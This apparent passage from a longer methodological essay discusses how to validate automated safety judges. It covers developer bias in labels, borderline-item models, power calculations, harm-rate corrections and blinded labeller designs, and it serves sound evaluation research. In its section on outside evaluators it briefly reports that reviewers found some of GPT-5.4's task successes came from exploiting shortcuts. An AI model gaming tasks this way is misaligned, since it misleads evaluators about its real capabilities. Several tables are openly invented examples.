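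Ariel and Laban give an example of how such decisions come about. The authors, one of them a doctor, disagreed about advice that gave a patient practical steps but ignored a medical limit. The doctor scored it 0 out of 3 for advancing the patient's goal, and the other author scored it 2. They then added a rule capping such advice at 1, which brought their scores to 0 and 1. Someone who had never seen the rule could reasonably give the advice a 2.

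Most people who use a metric's results have never read its rubric. If a company reports that its chatbot gave harmful answers in 2% of conversations, parents and regulators will take "harmful" in its ordinary sense. Suppose ordinary readers would find harmful answers in 6% of those conversations. The judge may follow the company's rubric perfectly and agree with the company's own labels, but the public would still underestimate how often the chatbot gives harmful answers.

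The outsiders' ratings in Ariel and Laban's study show that the two readings can differ. The outsiders first used the rubric to score how well each response advanced the user's goal, and their average scores agreed closely with the authors' scores (weighted kappa of 0.89). The survey also asked them how helpful each response was, without a rubric, and these ratings correlated at only 0.42 with the authors' goal scores. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, and a helpful response can do more than advance a stated goal, but the difference is large for the same people reading the same responses.

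Another plain question, whether the chatbot had put being nice ahead of being useful, came closer to the rubric. The answers correlated at 0.62 and 0.67 with the scores for displaced help. The outsiders had been applying the rubric in the same survey, so it may have influenced how they read the question.

A developer's authority over a definition is also limited. Shankar and colleagues observed that developers change their definitions as they read outputs, and a rule that exists only in a developer's head doesn't help anyone else who runs the metric. Ariel and Laban say that authors who wrote a rubric together will agree "almost by construction", and they treat the outsiders' scores as the more important evidence.

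The judge may not be following the written definition either. Mao replaced the names of the judge's labels with neutral codes and left every definition unchanged. Rerunning the original prompt gave verdicts that matched the earlier ones at a kappa of 0.91 to 0.95, but with the codes, kappa fell to 0.57. Some of the judge's verdicts therefore depended on what words such as "answered" usually suggest. If a safety judge treats the word "harmful" in the same way, its developer can't assume that it applies the rubric's definition.

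Both sides of this argument can be right. One side defends the claim that the judge follows its rubric, and the other questions whether the judge finds what most people would call harmful. A paper that uses the word "harmful" in its title or abstract is usually claiming that its judge does both.

### An experiment to separate bias, expertise and definition

To separate the explanations, a researcher would have several groups label the same outputs and change one thing at a time. Suppose the results looked like this:

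| Labellers | Instructions | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | "Is this answer harmful?" | 78% |
| Ordinary readers | The written rubric | 83% |
| Outside experts | The written rubric | 86% |
| Outside experts | The rubric and the developer's worked examples | 88% |
| Developers | The rubric and the developer's worked examples | 91% |

In this invented case, five percentage points of the difference come from the rubric's departure from ordinary meaning, three from expertise, and two from parts of the definition that the developer had conveyed only through examples. The last three points separate developers from outside experts with the same instructions. Bias could explain at most these three points, and some of them may come from the developers' longer experience with the rubric.

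A second judge can help to split those last three points by cause. It would use the same rubric but run on a different model, and the developers would not have helped test it. A better grasp of the rubric should raise the developers' agreement with both judges, while hoping for a good result or being able to guess the judge's verdicts should mainly raise agreement with their own. If the developers' agreement is three points higher than outside experts' on their own judge and one point higher on the other, about two points are specific to their own judge. The study of hidden quirks allows a crude version of this test, with the AI raters as the other judges. On the main question, the author agreed with them slightly more than with the paper's own judge.

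A researcher could also test the effect of a stake experimentally. They would give outside experts the same training, then promise a random half of them a bonus if the judge passes its validation. Any difference between the two groups' labels would then be due to the bonus. A small bonus is a weaker stake than months of work on a judge, so a null result wouldn't show that developers are unbiased.

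Every group has to follow the same labeling procedure. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) shows how much the procedure can affect agreement with a judge. An expert agreed with 36 of 40 matches that the judge had found between predictions and later papers, after seeing its reasoning and reconsidering any disagreements. In a follow-up, eight people who couldn't see the judge's output confirmed only about 46% of its matches. All eight were authors or members of the research group, so bringing in outsiders can't explain the drop. Agreement may also have been lower because the eight had only brief instructions, while the judge had detailed scoring levels.

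Labels made with AI assistance need the same control. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) replaced a set of labels that two people had made with an LLM's help. Two outsiders who worked without AI tools reached the same label in only 31 of 55 cases.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that on 10% of outputs, only one of the developer and the outsider agrees with the judge. Detecting a three-percentage-point gap between their rates of agreement with the judge, with 80% probability, would then take about 870 outputs. Including more borderline outputs would reduce that number, since bias can affect those labels most. The experiment would also need several developers working on several judges, because one person's labels can't show how developers label in general.

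Kutsyk and Zieliński could remove some of the uncertainty with much less work by recalculating the author's kappa on just the 82 answers for which the volunteers had a majority. If it stayed near 0.61, the gap could not be due to those answers being harder.

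## Estimating how far a reported score may be overstated

Most readers can't rerun a validation with outside labellers. They have one published figure, such as 93% agreement with human labels, and perhaps a sentence about who did the labelling. With a few assumptions, they can still work out how much of that figure could depend on the choice of labeller.

### A model of borderline items

A developer and an outsider will usually give a clear item the same label, so suppose that the judge agrees with them at different rates only on borderline items. Let b be the share of items that are borderline. The judge matches the developer on a fraction p of these and the outsider on a fraction q. On clear items, it matches each of them on a fraction c.

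Agreement with the developer = (1 − b)c + bp

Agreement with outsiders = (1 − b)c + bq

The clear items cancel when one line is subtracted from the other, so the developer's labels overstate agreement by b(p − q).

If b = 0.2, c = 0.96, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, clear items contribute (1 − 0.2) × 0.96, or 76.8 percentage points, to both figures. Borderline items add 16 points with the developer's labels and 10 with the outsiders' labels.

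| | Developer's labels | Outsiders' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92.8% | 86.8% |
| Kappa, if judge and labellers each mark half the items unsafe | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Kappa, if judge and labellers each mark 10% unsafe | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The same six points matter much more when unsafe outputs are rare. In the last row, the judge catches 64% of the outputs the developer marked unsafe but only 34% of those the outsiders marked unsafe.

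The model assumes that both groups label the same outputs under the same rubric and are equally careful on clear items. If the outsiders make more mistakes on those items, the measured gap will be larger than b(p − q), and the excess will be unrelated to the developer's leanings. Calling the gap an overstatement also treats the outsiders' labels as the standard, which may be wrong in a specialised field.

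The reported score is too low whenever q is larger than p. A developer who is more lenient than the judge, or who tries too hard not to favour it, might match it on only 40% of borderline items. With b = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the reported score would be two points too low. Mao's astronomy study had a gap in this direction.

### Plausible sizes for the gap

If outsiders split evenly on a borderline item, the judge will match half of them whichever verdict it gives, so q is 50% and p − q can't exceed 50 percentage points. The grading experiments suggest that p is about 64%. A labeller who sees the judge's verdicts and gives way in half of all disagreements would have a p of 75%. The table shows the overstatement in percentage points.

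| Borderline share | Bias as in the grading experiments (p = 0.64) | Gives way half the time (p = 0.75) | Always sides with the judge (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 7.5 | 15 |

Published agreement between human labellers can help a reader choose a row. The annotators that Huang and colleagues recruited disagreed with each other on 11.1% of items. Two people disagree half the time on items that split evenly, so about 22% of the items would be borderline if all the disagreement came from such items. A labeller who always sided with the judge would raise the score by half of that, or 11 points. If the splits are less even, more items are borderline, but the judge can already match most outsiders on them, so siding with it raises the score less. The rate at which outsiders disagree with one another is therefore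 a rough ceiling on the overstatement, unless the judge often takes the side that most outsiders reject.

A borderline share of 20% is not extreme. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) themselves labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, without discussing hard cases. In the seven studies where they agreed most, pairs of them gave the same label about 87% of the time on average. The same calculation would put the borderline share there at about 26%. Some of their disagreements were probably slips, and safety rubrics may be clearer or vaguer than theirs.

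### How many items it takes to detect the gap

The usual test for comparing two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items is McNemar's. It uses only the items on which exactly one of the two labellers agrees with the judge. Let d be the share of such items and g the gap between the two agreement rates. The number of items needed for 80% power at the 5% level, by the formula that a dental trial protocol, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, also uses, is:

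n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

In the worked example, suppose the developer and the outsider give every clear item the same label and decide borderline items independently. The developer alone matches the judge on 8% of all items, and the outsider alone on 2%, so d is 0.10 and g is 0.06. The formula then gives about 215 items, each labelled by both people. If their mistakes on clear items were also independent, d would rise to 0.16 and the number of items to about 350.

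The next table shows the chance of detecting the six-point gap at various sample sizes if a developer and an outsider had both labeled every item yes or no.

| Items | Where a sample of this size occurs | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | *Bloom* | About 20% |
| 60 | Responses with authors' labels in *PrivacyAlign* | About 30% |
| 100 | Items with a second human label in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) | About 47% |
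| 170 | Median human evaluation in the survey by Mei and colleagues | About 70% |
| 215 | – | About 80% |
| 1,000 | Meguimtsop and colleagues | Over 99% |

The median of 170 isn't far below 215, but it includes all labelled items, regardless of who labelled them, and most validations lack a second set of labels from a different kind of labeller. Sample sizes in that survey ranged from 10 to 23,040, and Mei and colleagues found no paper that had used a power analysis to choose its sample size. A small study that finds no significant difference between developers and outsiders is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

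Giving the two people different items is much less efficient, because detecting the same gap would take about 400 items each. It also leaves the cause of the gap unclear. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges each agreed more with one annotator than with another, by 5 to 12 points, but the annotators had labelled separate samples of about 100 claims. One annotator may have been more lenient on borderline claims, as the paper suggests when discussing one of the judges, but one sample may also have been easier.

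The choice of test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions of the McNemar test have considerably less power than the standard version.

### Correcting a headline harm rate

Readers often care less about agreement than about a headline such as "the chatbot gave harmful answers in 10% of conversations". If people have labelled random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged outputs, anyone can correct that rate:

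Corrected rate = (flagged share × share of flags confirmed) + (unflagged share × share found harmful)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of outputs. The developer confirms 95% of the flags and finds 1% of the unflagged outputs harmful. Outsiders confirm 80% of the flags and find 6% of the unflagged outputs harmful.

| Labels | From flagged outputs | From unflagged outputs | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
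| Developer's | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Outsiders' | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8.0% | 0.90 × 0.06 = 5.4% | 13.4% |

The outsiders reject more of the judge's flags but still get a higher harm rate, because they find harm in some of the unflagged outputs, which are nine times as numerous as the flagged ones. Their labels also lower raw agreement by six points, from 98.6% to 92.6%. But a fall in agreement doesn't always mean that the reported harm rate was too low. If the outsiders had rejected many flags and found no harm in the unflagged outputs, the corrected rate would have fallen.

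Correcting the rate doesn't remove a labeller's bias, because the formula replaces the judge's verdicts with the labeller's. A developer who labels both samples and reports a corrected rate of 10.4% has shown only that the judge reproduces the developer's own rate.

*The Culture Within* shows how far a judge's score can be from the annotators' even when agreement looks good. Its annotators agreed with one of its judges on 85.7% of labels about whether a response fitted a documented cultural norm, but the judge labelled 48.6% of the responses as fitting and the annotators labelled 59.0%. The judge was stricter in 13 of the 15 disagreements, so few of them cancelled out. In general, the two rates can differ by at most the rate of disagreement, here 14.3 percentage points, and only if every disagreement goes the same way.

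The sample of unflagged outputs needs to be large. If outsiders label 100 unflagged outputs and find six harmful, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 12%. Even if the 80% figure for flagged outputs were exact, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 10.5% to 19%.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such samples. If a judge scores N outputs and people review a random fraction π of them, the result is as precise as n* human labels without a judge when

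1/n* = (1/N)[1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π]

Here R² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. A developer's labels can make the number of human reviews needed look smaller than it is. In the worked example with half the items unsafe, the correlation equals kappa, so R² is 0.73 with the developer's labels and 0.54 with the outsiders'. For 2,000 outputs, the formula gives 58 reviews using the developer's R² and 97 using the outsiders' to match the precision of 200 human labels.

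Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the flagged-and-unflagged correction works only if a flag is as likely to be right in the labelled sample as in the outputs being scored. This is true of a random sample of the same chatbot's outputs, but may not be true of labels from last year's chatbot, because a flag is less often right when harmful outputs are rarer.

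They prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses the judge's recall and its specificity, the share of safe outputs that it clears:

Corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The outsiders' labels above imply that the judge has a recall of 60% and a specificity of 98%. Suppose it flags 20% of a new chatbot's outputs. If 80% of flagged outputs and 6% of unflagged ones are harmful, as before, the harm rate is 20.8%. If instead the judge still catches the same share of harmful outputs and clears the same share of safe ones, the harm rate is 30.8%, which is the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

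The denominator is Youden's J, so the estimate becomes unstable when the judge is weak. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that it fails completely when J is zero, because the judge then flags harmful and safe outputs at the same rate. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity gives a positive verdict on 30% of a very large test set, about 200 labelled examples are needed to bring the interval below ten percentage points. Their method treats the human labels as correct, so any bias in the labels also biases the estimate.

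### Comparing two models

If a judge has the same recall and false alarm rate for two models, its errors shrink the measured gap between them but keep their order. Random errors also have little effect in a large test. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares models' safety across countries, ran 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped its judge's labels at the observed rates of disagreement and at higher rates. The average rank correlation with the original order of models stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. According to the paper, this does not rule out systematic bias.

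A judge's errors don't cancel out in a comparison when it treats the models differently, even if it is equally accurate on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports rates of 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its safe ones, but 76% and 16% for the second system. The paper also cites researchers who noticed that their judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, a mistake that was rare with other models.

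Whether anyone notices such a difference can depend on who does the labelling. For example, model X might give subtly bad advice that both the judge and the judge's developer tend to excuse, while model Y's failures are more obvious.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged by the judge | 10% | 12% |
| Corrected with the developer's labels (95% and 1% for both) | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| Outsiders' labels: flags confirmed | 80% | 80% |
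| Outsiders' labels: unflagged outputs found harmful | 6% | 2% |
| Corrected with outsiders' labels | 13.4% | 11.4% |

Model Y looks worse than model X by the judge's count and the developer's labels, but better by the outsiders' labels. If outsiders had found 6% of each model's unflagged outputs harmful, both rates would have risen and Y would still have looked worse. Kutsyk and Zieliński made this kind of correction for two methods in seven settings, using labels from all their raters, and the ranking of the methods changed in only one setting.

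Each model needs its own labelled sample, because a correction borrowed from another model can increase the error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Applying one shared Rogan–Gladen correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A different method with separate labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

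### Estimating b, p and q from released labels

If a paper releases every labeller's answers, a reader can calculate the gap directly. On the items that both the developer and outsiders labelled, it is the judge's agreement with the developer minus its agreement with outsiders. Estimating b, p and q separately helps to explain the gap, because a gap on borderline items fits bias or an interpretation of the rubric that the two groups don't share, while a gap on clear items suggests that one group was careless.

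To do this, a reader needs three outsiders as well as the developer:

1. Use two of the outsiders to sort the items, and treat those on which they disagree as borderline.
2. Calculate p as the share of these items on which the judge matches the developer.
3. Calculate q as the share on which it matches the third outsider.

The first two outsiders' labels can't be used to estimate q. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no label, the judge must match exactly one of them, so q would be 0.5 whatever the judge did. Nakamura and colleagues held out a third labeller for a similar comparison. In the seven more reliable studies, language models matched the third labeller on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they disagreed.

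Disagreements between two labellers will also miss many borderline items. If outsiders would split evenly on 20% of items, two labellers will disagree on only half of those, or 10% of all items. Multiplying that observed 10% by p − q gives three points instead of six. Doubling the observed share roughly corrects for this, but it overcorrects if some of the disagreements were careless mistakes.

Researchers can measure b more directly by letting labellers mark both answers as reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends collecting answers this way, because a forced choice hides which items had two defensible labels. In its test with five commercial models rating toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for such items.

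Released labels may still lack the comparison a reader wants. *ProactBench* (2026) publishes every rater's scores from a study of 275 items. These scores could help to estimate b and q for its judge, but not p, because the raters were crowd workers.

### When no labels are available

A reader who has the outputs and the rubric can have several language models label the outputs and treat the items they disagree on as probably borderline. Nakamura and colleagues found that 13 models disagreed roughly three times as much on texts where the human labellers disagreed as on texts where they agreed. This method gives only a rough value for b, since models can make the same mistake, and it can't be used to estimate p or q.

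They also suggest reporting a range for the rate itself, counting every borderline item first as negative and then as positive. If 6% of outputs are clearly harmful and another 20% are borderline, the harm rate lies between 6% and 26%. Such a range is often too wide to be useful, but it shows how much a single figure depends on how someone classified the borderline items.

When only a score is published, the table of plausible gaps is the best guide. Suppose a developer reports 92.8% agreement and nothing else. If a fifth of the items are borderline and outsiders split evenly on them, agreement with outsiders could be as low as 82.8%. On that assumption, the judge meets an 80% requirement but may not meet a 90% one. Subtracting a typical gap and reporting the result as the true score would be a mistake, because p and q are unknown and agreement with outsiders may even be higher than the reported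 score. Similarly, if two models' harm rates differ by two points and nobody has released labels for each model, the judge's verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which model is safer.

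## Designing a validation with independent, blinded labellers

A developer planning a validation can avoid much of this guesswork by having outsiders label the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer has to take the steps below in order. Most require few resources, but a mistake in an early step, such as revising the rubric after looking at the sample, is hard to fix later.

### Fix the claim and the rubric

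The developer first writes down whether the validation is meant to show that the judge applies its rubric correctly or that the judge finds what most people would call harmful. For the first claim, the labellers must have studied the rubric. For the second, they must answer a plain question without having seen the rubric, so a developer who wants to make both claims needs two groups.

After that, the rubric has to stay fixed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends dividing test items into three sets. Evaluators explore with two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items, and don't look at the remaining 20% to 30% until the final evaluation. The advice is about prompts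 for the model under test, but the same split stops a developer from adjusting a judge to fit the sample used to validate it.

The suggested percentages can leave too few outputs for validation. A developer with 500 outputs would keep 100 to 150 for the final test, but the earlier example needed about 215 to detect a six-point gap between a developer and an outsider. It is safer to set the size of the validation sample first and tune the judge on the rest.

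The rubric also needs a rule for ambiguous outputs. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the students who compared chatbots' answers with the correct ones had instructions to mark ambiguous answers as wrong. A rule like this makes labels more consistent. The judge needs the same rule, but the paper's example judge prompt doesn't include it. Alternatively, labellers can mark both labels as reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend.

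### Have someone else draw the outputs

Someone who didn't build the judge should control which outputs people label. A simple way to do this is to fix the list of eligible outputs, write a script that picks from it at random, and then ask an outsider for the random seed, the number that determines what the script picks. This prevents the developer from trying different seeds until the script picks an easy sample.

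A plain random sample shows how the judge performs in normal use, but it may contain very few unsafe outputs. If the judge flags 5% of outputs, a random sample of 450 will include only about 22 flagged ones. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LongDS-Bench*, a data analysis benchmark, by balancing their sample. They chose 450 answers, spread evenly over six subject areas and five models, aiming for 225 that the judge had marked correct and 225 that it had marked incorrect. Their annotators agreed with the judge on 93.1% of the answers (kappa 0.86).

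Results from a balanced sample need to be reweighted to match the real mix of verdicts. In the paper, the annotators confirmed 207 of 229 "correct" verdicts and 212 of 221 "incorrect" ones. If the judge normally marked only 10% of answers correct, the same rates would give a raw agreement of about 95% and a kappa of 0.77. The labellers shouldn't know how the sample was balanced, because if they know the judge flagged half the outputs, they may aim to mark half unsafe.

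### Choose the labellers

No type of labeller is best on every count.

| Labeller | Cost | Skill | Stake in the judge | Access to sensitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Low | Good enough for everyday advice | Little, apart from wanting more work | Poor |
| Paid experts | High | Highest in their own field | Little, unless they rely on the developer for work | Possible under a confidentiality agreement |
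| Staff from another team | Salary only | Often good | Some, through the company's results | Easy |
| Outside evaluators | High | Usually high | Little, unless they built the judge | Depends on the company |
| AI raters | Very low | Varies by topic | None, but may share the judge's mistakes | Easy |

Labelling can cost very little when the task is simple. The three students in *Flaw or Artifact?* each labelled 3,600 answers in about six hours for a $75 gift card, the most their department allowed. That is about six seconds and two cents per label. They could work this fast because they were comparing answers with a known solution, and each question appeared with 12 answers. By contrast, reading a long conversation for signs of manipulation takes minutes.

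Crowd workers are a poor choice of labeller when the automated judge may be more accurate than they are. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared language models with non-expert human graders in a small pilot. In several cases, the best automated method was at least as accurate as the human graders and cost less than a thousandth as much. If such a judge disagrees with crowd workers about a biology answer, the workers may well be wrong. Dev and colleagues urge developers to validate automated graders against experts in the subject.

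Experts may be scarce, and the few who exist may have helped build the judge. One solution is to use experts only for questions that need them. An expert could decide whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, while other labellers decide whether the chatbot refused. Two teams working on similar judges could also label each other's outputs, provided neither sees the other's verdicts.

Staff from another team are often the only people who can legally read users' private conversations. They are a reasonable choice if their own work doesn't depend on the judge, but a paper should describe them as employees. A company can also bring outsiders into its secure system, where they can read outputs without copying them. The same arrangement suits hazardous material such as weapons instructions, although the labellers then need vetting as well as expertise. Removing the dangerous details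 before labelling is less satisfactory, because the labellers and the judge then rate different text.

Outside evaluators have the strongest claim to independence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits of third-party assessments. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of what outsiders can find. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and discounting these reduced the estimate to about six hours. But an outside evaluator who builds a judge becomes its developer, and needs other people to label the outputs used to validate it.

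A labelling company may have no stake in a judge but still want repeat business from its developer, which gives it a reason to supply the labels the developer seems to prefer. The developer can reduce this pressure by agreeing on a fee in advance that doesn't depend on the results, or by having a university or another third party hire and instruct the labellers. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, starting with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. Assessors would then depend less on any one company, though they would still depend on the industry.

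AI raters are best used alongside people, mainly to find borderline outputs for them to label.

### Hide the verdict, the system and the hypothesis

Three of the validations above withheld different information from their labellers. Xu and colleagues' annotators saw the question, the reference answer and the model's response, but not the judge's score or its reasons. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study of how chatbots react when users challenge them, a second expert relabelled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The students in *Flaw or Artifact?* didn't know the paper's topic. A careful developer would take all three precautions and also hide the model's name from the labellers.

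Xu and colleagues also provide a rough comparison of hidden and visible labels. An AI system had sorted the models' mistakes into categories. When annotators categorised 200 mistakes without seeing the system's choice, they agreed with it 81.5% of the time. When they checked another 200 with the system's choice and its evidence in view, they agreed 89.0% of the time. Since the two sets contained different mistakes, the 7.5-point gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of seeing the system's choice and evidence. But the team had deliberately included hard cases in the second set, which should have lowered agreement.

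Labellers don't need to know who built the judge, what result its developer hopes for, or even that a judge is being validated. They can still tell from the rubric that the study is about safety, and they need a warning before they read disturbing material.

The person who prepares the labelling file should shuffle the outputs, give them new identification numbers and delete hidden columns. If an answer names the chatbot's maker, that person can blank out the name but should record the change, because the judge was given the original text.

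### Collect the labels separately and settle disagreements

Labellers should work alone, and the developer should keep their first answers even if they later change them. The developer can answer questions about the rubric in writing, to all labellers at once, without knowing which output prompted each question. In the hidden-category test by Xu and colleagues, uncertain annotators had a follow-up discussion to clarify the criteria before they settled on a category. Xu and colleagues don't state who took part. A developer who leads such a discussion can influence the labels on borderline cases, which are the ones blinding should protect.

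A fixed number of labels can cover many outputs once or fewer outputs twice. Xu and colleagues had one annotator per answer, which gave them a fairly precise agreement figure but no measure of how often people agreed with one another. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used a similar number of labels, with one expert labelling 320 responses and a second relabelling 100 of them. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.67 between the first expert and the judge, which shows that people also found the task difficult. But the paper mentions blinding only for the second expert and doesn't report how well the judge agreed with that expert.

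With three labellers and a yes-or-no question, the majority can settle every disagreement without an adjudicator. If three are too expensive, two can label everything and a third can decide the disputed outputs, as an adjudication committee does in a medical trial. The third person should also receive some undisputed outputs, so that they can't tell which ones are in dispute. Discussion among the labellers is a weaker option because a confident person can win over the others. With any of these methods, the paper should also report the judge's agreement with each labeller's first answers, because a majority vote hides how often the labellers disagreed.

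### Fix the analysis and release the labels

A developer who decides how to analyse the labels after seeing them can choose the most flattering method. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge sorted responses by whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. When the two experts agreed with each other, the judge matched them on only 44.9% of responses. Merging the four categories into two raised that figure to 85.2%. The paper reports both figures, but a developer who published only the second would make the judge seem far more accurate.

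The International Network calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluation, meaning that researchers agree on their methods and aims before they collect data. A preregistered plan for a validation should name the main statistic, the pass mark, the number of outputs and any weights. It should also state how the analysis will treat missing labels and when the developer may exclude a labeller. It is fair to exclude labellers for failing obvious test questions, but not for disagreeing with the judge.

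Once the analysis is finished, the developer can publish a table with one row per output, giving its identification number, the model, how it entered the sample, the judge's verdict and every person's label. Readers can use the table to recalculate agreement, kappa or the gap between developers and outsiders without reading any outputs, so hazardous or private text is no reason to withhold the labels. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar approach from its Canadian counterpart, which favours maximum transparency about methods, with "selective disclosure" for sensitive material such as data on chemical weapons. Readers need the outputs to check whether the labels were sensible, so it helps to publish the harmless ones in full.

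### A cheaper design for small teams

If a small team can't afford to have outsiders label everything, a developer can label the whole sample while outsiders relabel the borderline outputs, where bias is most likely, and a random subset of the rest.

Suppose a developer labels 400 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team then classes 80 of them as borderline, because several other language models disagree on them or the developer marked them as doubtful. It shouldn't simply pick the outputs on which the developer and the judge disagree, because a developer who favours the judge will agree with it too often. Three outsiders label the 80 borderline outputs and a random 80 of the other 320, mixed together so that the outsiders can't tell which are which.

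| Outputs | Judge matches developer | Judge matches outsiders' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline (80) | 64 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Other (320) | 307 of 320 | 77 of a random 80 |
| Weighted total | 93% | 87% |

Borderline outputs make up a fifth of the sample, so overall agreement with the outsiders is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 96.25%, or 87%, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 91%. Without the weights, agreement would appear to be 117 out of 160, or 73%, which is far too low because half of the relabelled outputs are borderline.

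If the team has found all the borderline outputs and everyone agrees on the clear ones, this design has about a 97% chance of detecting a true six-point gap, compared with about 67% for a random sample of 160. If the team has found only half of the borderline outputs, the chance falls to about 67%, so in this example even a poor selection does no worse than a random one.

The next table shows the cost if each output takes two minutes and each outsider spends another 40 minutes on the rubric and practice cases. The hourly rates are assumptions.

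| | Relabel 160 outputs | Relabel all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per outsider | 6 hours | 14 hours |
| Three outsiders at $25 an hour | $450 | $1,050 |
| Three experts at $150 an hour | $2,700 | $6,300 |

This design resembles the small blinded checks that Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against in clinical trials, but here the team reports the outsiders' 87%, with its interval, as the main result. It doesn't treat a lack of significant differences between the two sets of labels as proof that the developer was unbiased. A team that can get only 40 random outputs labelled can do the same, but the interval would be about ten points either way.

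### Signs that blinding has failed

Blinding can fail without anyone noticing, so it is worth checking for these signs after the labels are in:

- The labelling file contained model names, verdicts or an order that followed the verdicts.
- Labellers could identify the model. If outputs came equally from four models, guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so a rate of 60% would be a clear sign.
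- Labellers agreed with verdicts that were plainly wrong. The person who prepares the sample can include a few such outputs to test this.
- Agreement with the judge rose sharply after a meeting with the developer.
- Someone changed labels after seeing the verdicts, especially if most changes favoured the judge.

None of these proves that the labels are biased. For example, agreement may rise after a meeting because the developer cleared up a real misunderstanding. The developer can use the labellers' first answers to recalculate the result without the later changes.

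Asking labellers to guess the judge's verdicts is less useful. Most will guess that the judge's verdict matches their own, so if the judge is good, their guesses will often be right even if they haven't seen its verdicts. Correct guesses are more revealing when the labeller disagreed with the judge. If there are many of these, the labeller may have seen the verdicts or learned how the judge tends to rate outputs.

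### What current standards require

In its recent guidance on AI evaluation, the International Network recommends validating an automated judge "against human judgements on a representative sample", but it doesn't specify whether the people may be the judge's developers or whether they should be blinded. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how models tend to behave and of whether safeguards withstand attack, which many safety metrics are meant to measure.

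The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring independence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they search early and can't find anyone suitable. But the code's appendix on model evaluations has no rule about who labels outputs to validate an automated grader, so an outside evaluator could meet its requirements while using a grader that only the people who developed it had checked.

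In the United States, the standards agency NIST has published two relevant drafts, neither of them binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first, a set of preliminary, voluntary practices, in January 2026. The second is a framework to help organisations design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) announced it in August, and it was open for comment until October 6.

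OpenAI wants future standards for third-party evaluations to require details of the claim, the system tested, the budget and the checks on validity. Its list doesn't include who labelled the outputs used to validate a grader. None of the guidance described here requires a developer to use independent labellers, though a narrower certification scheme may.

### A disclosure statement

Authors can disclose the important facts in a short paragraph even if nobody requires it. For the invented low-cost study above, it could read:

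The developers finished the rubric before a colleague who had not worked on the judge drew a random validation sample of 400 outputs. One developer labelled all of them. Three outsiders, hired through a university, labelled 80 borderline outputs and a random 80 of the rest. No labeller saw the judge's verdicts or the models' names, and the outsiders did not know the purpose of the study. The outsiders' majority settled disagreements. The judge agreed with the developer on 93% of outputs and with the outsiders on an estimated 87% (95% interval 83% to 91%). All labels are public, but the text of 12 hazardous outputs is withheld.

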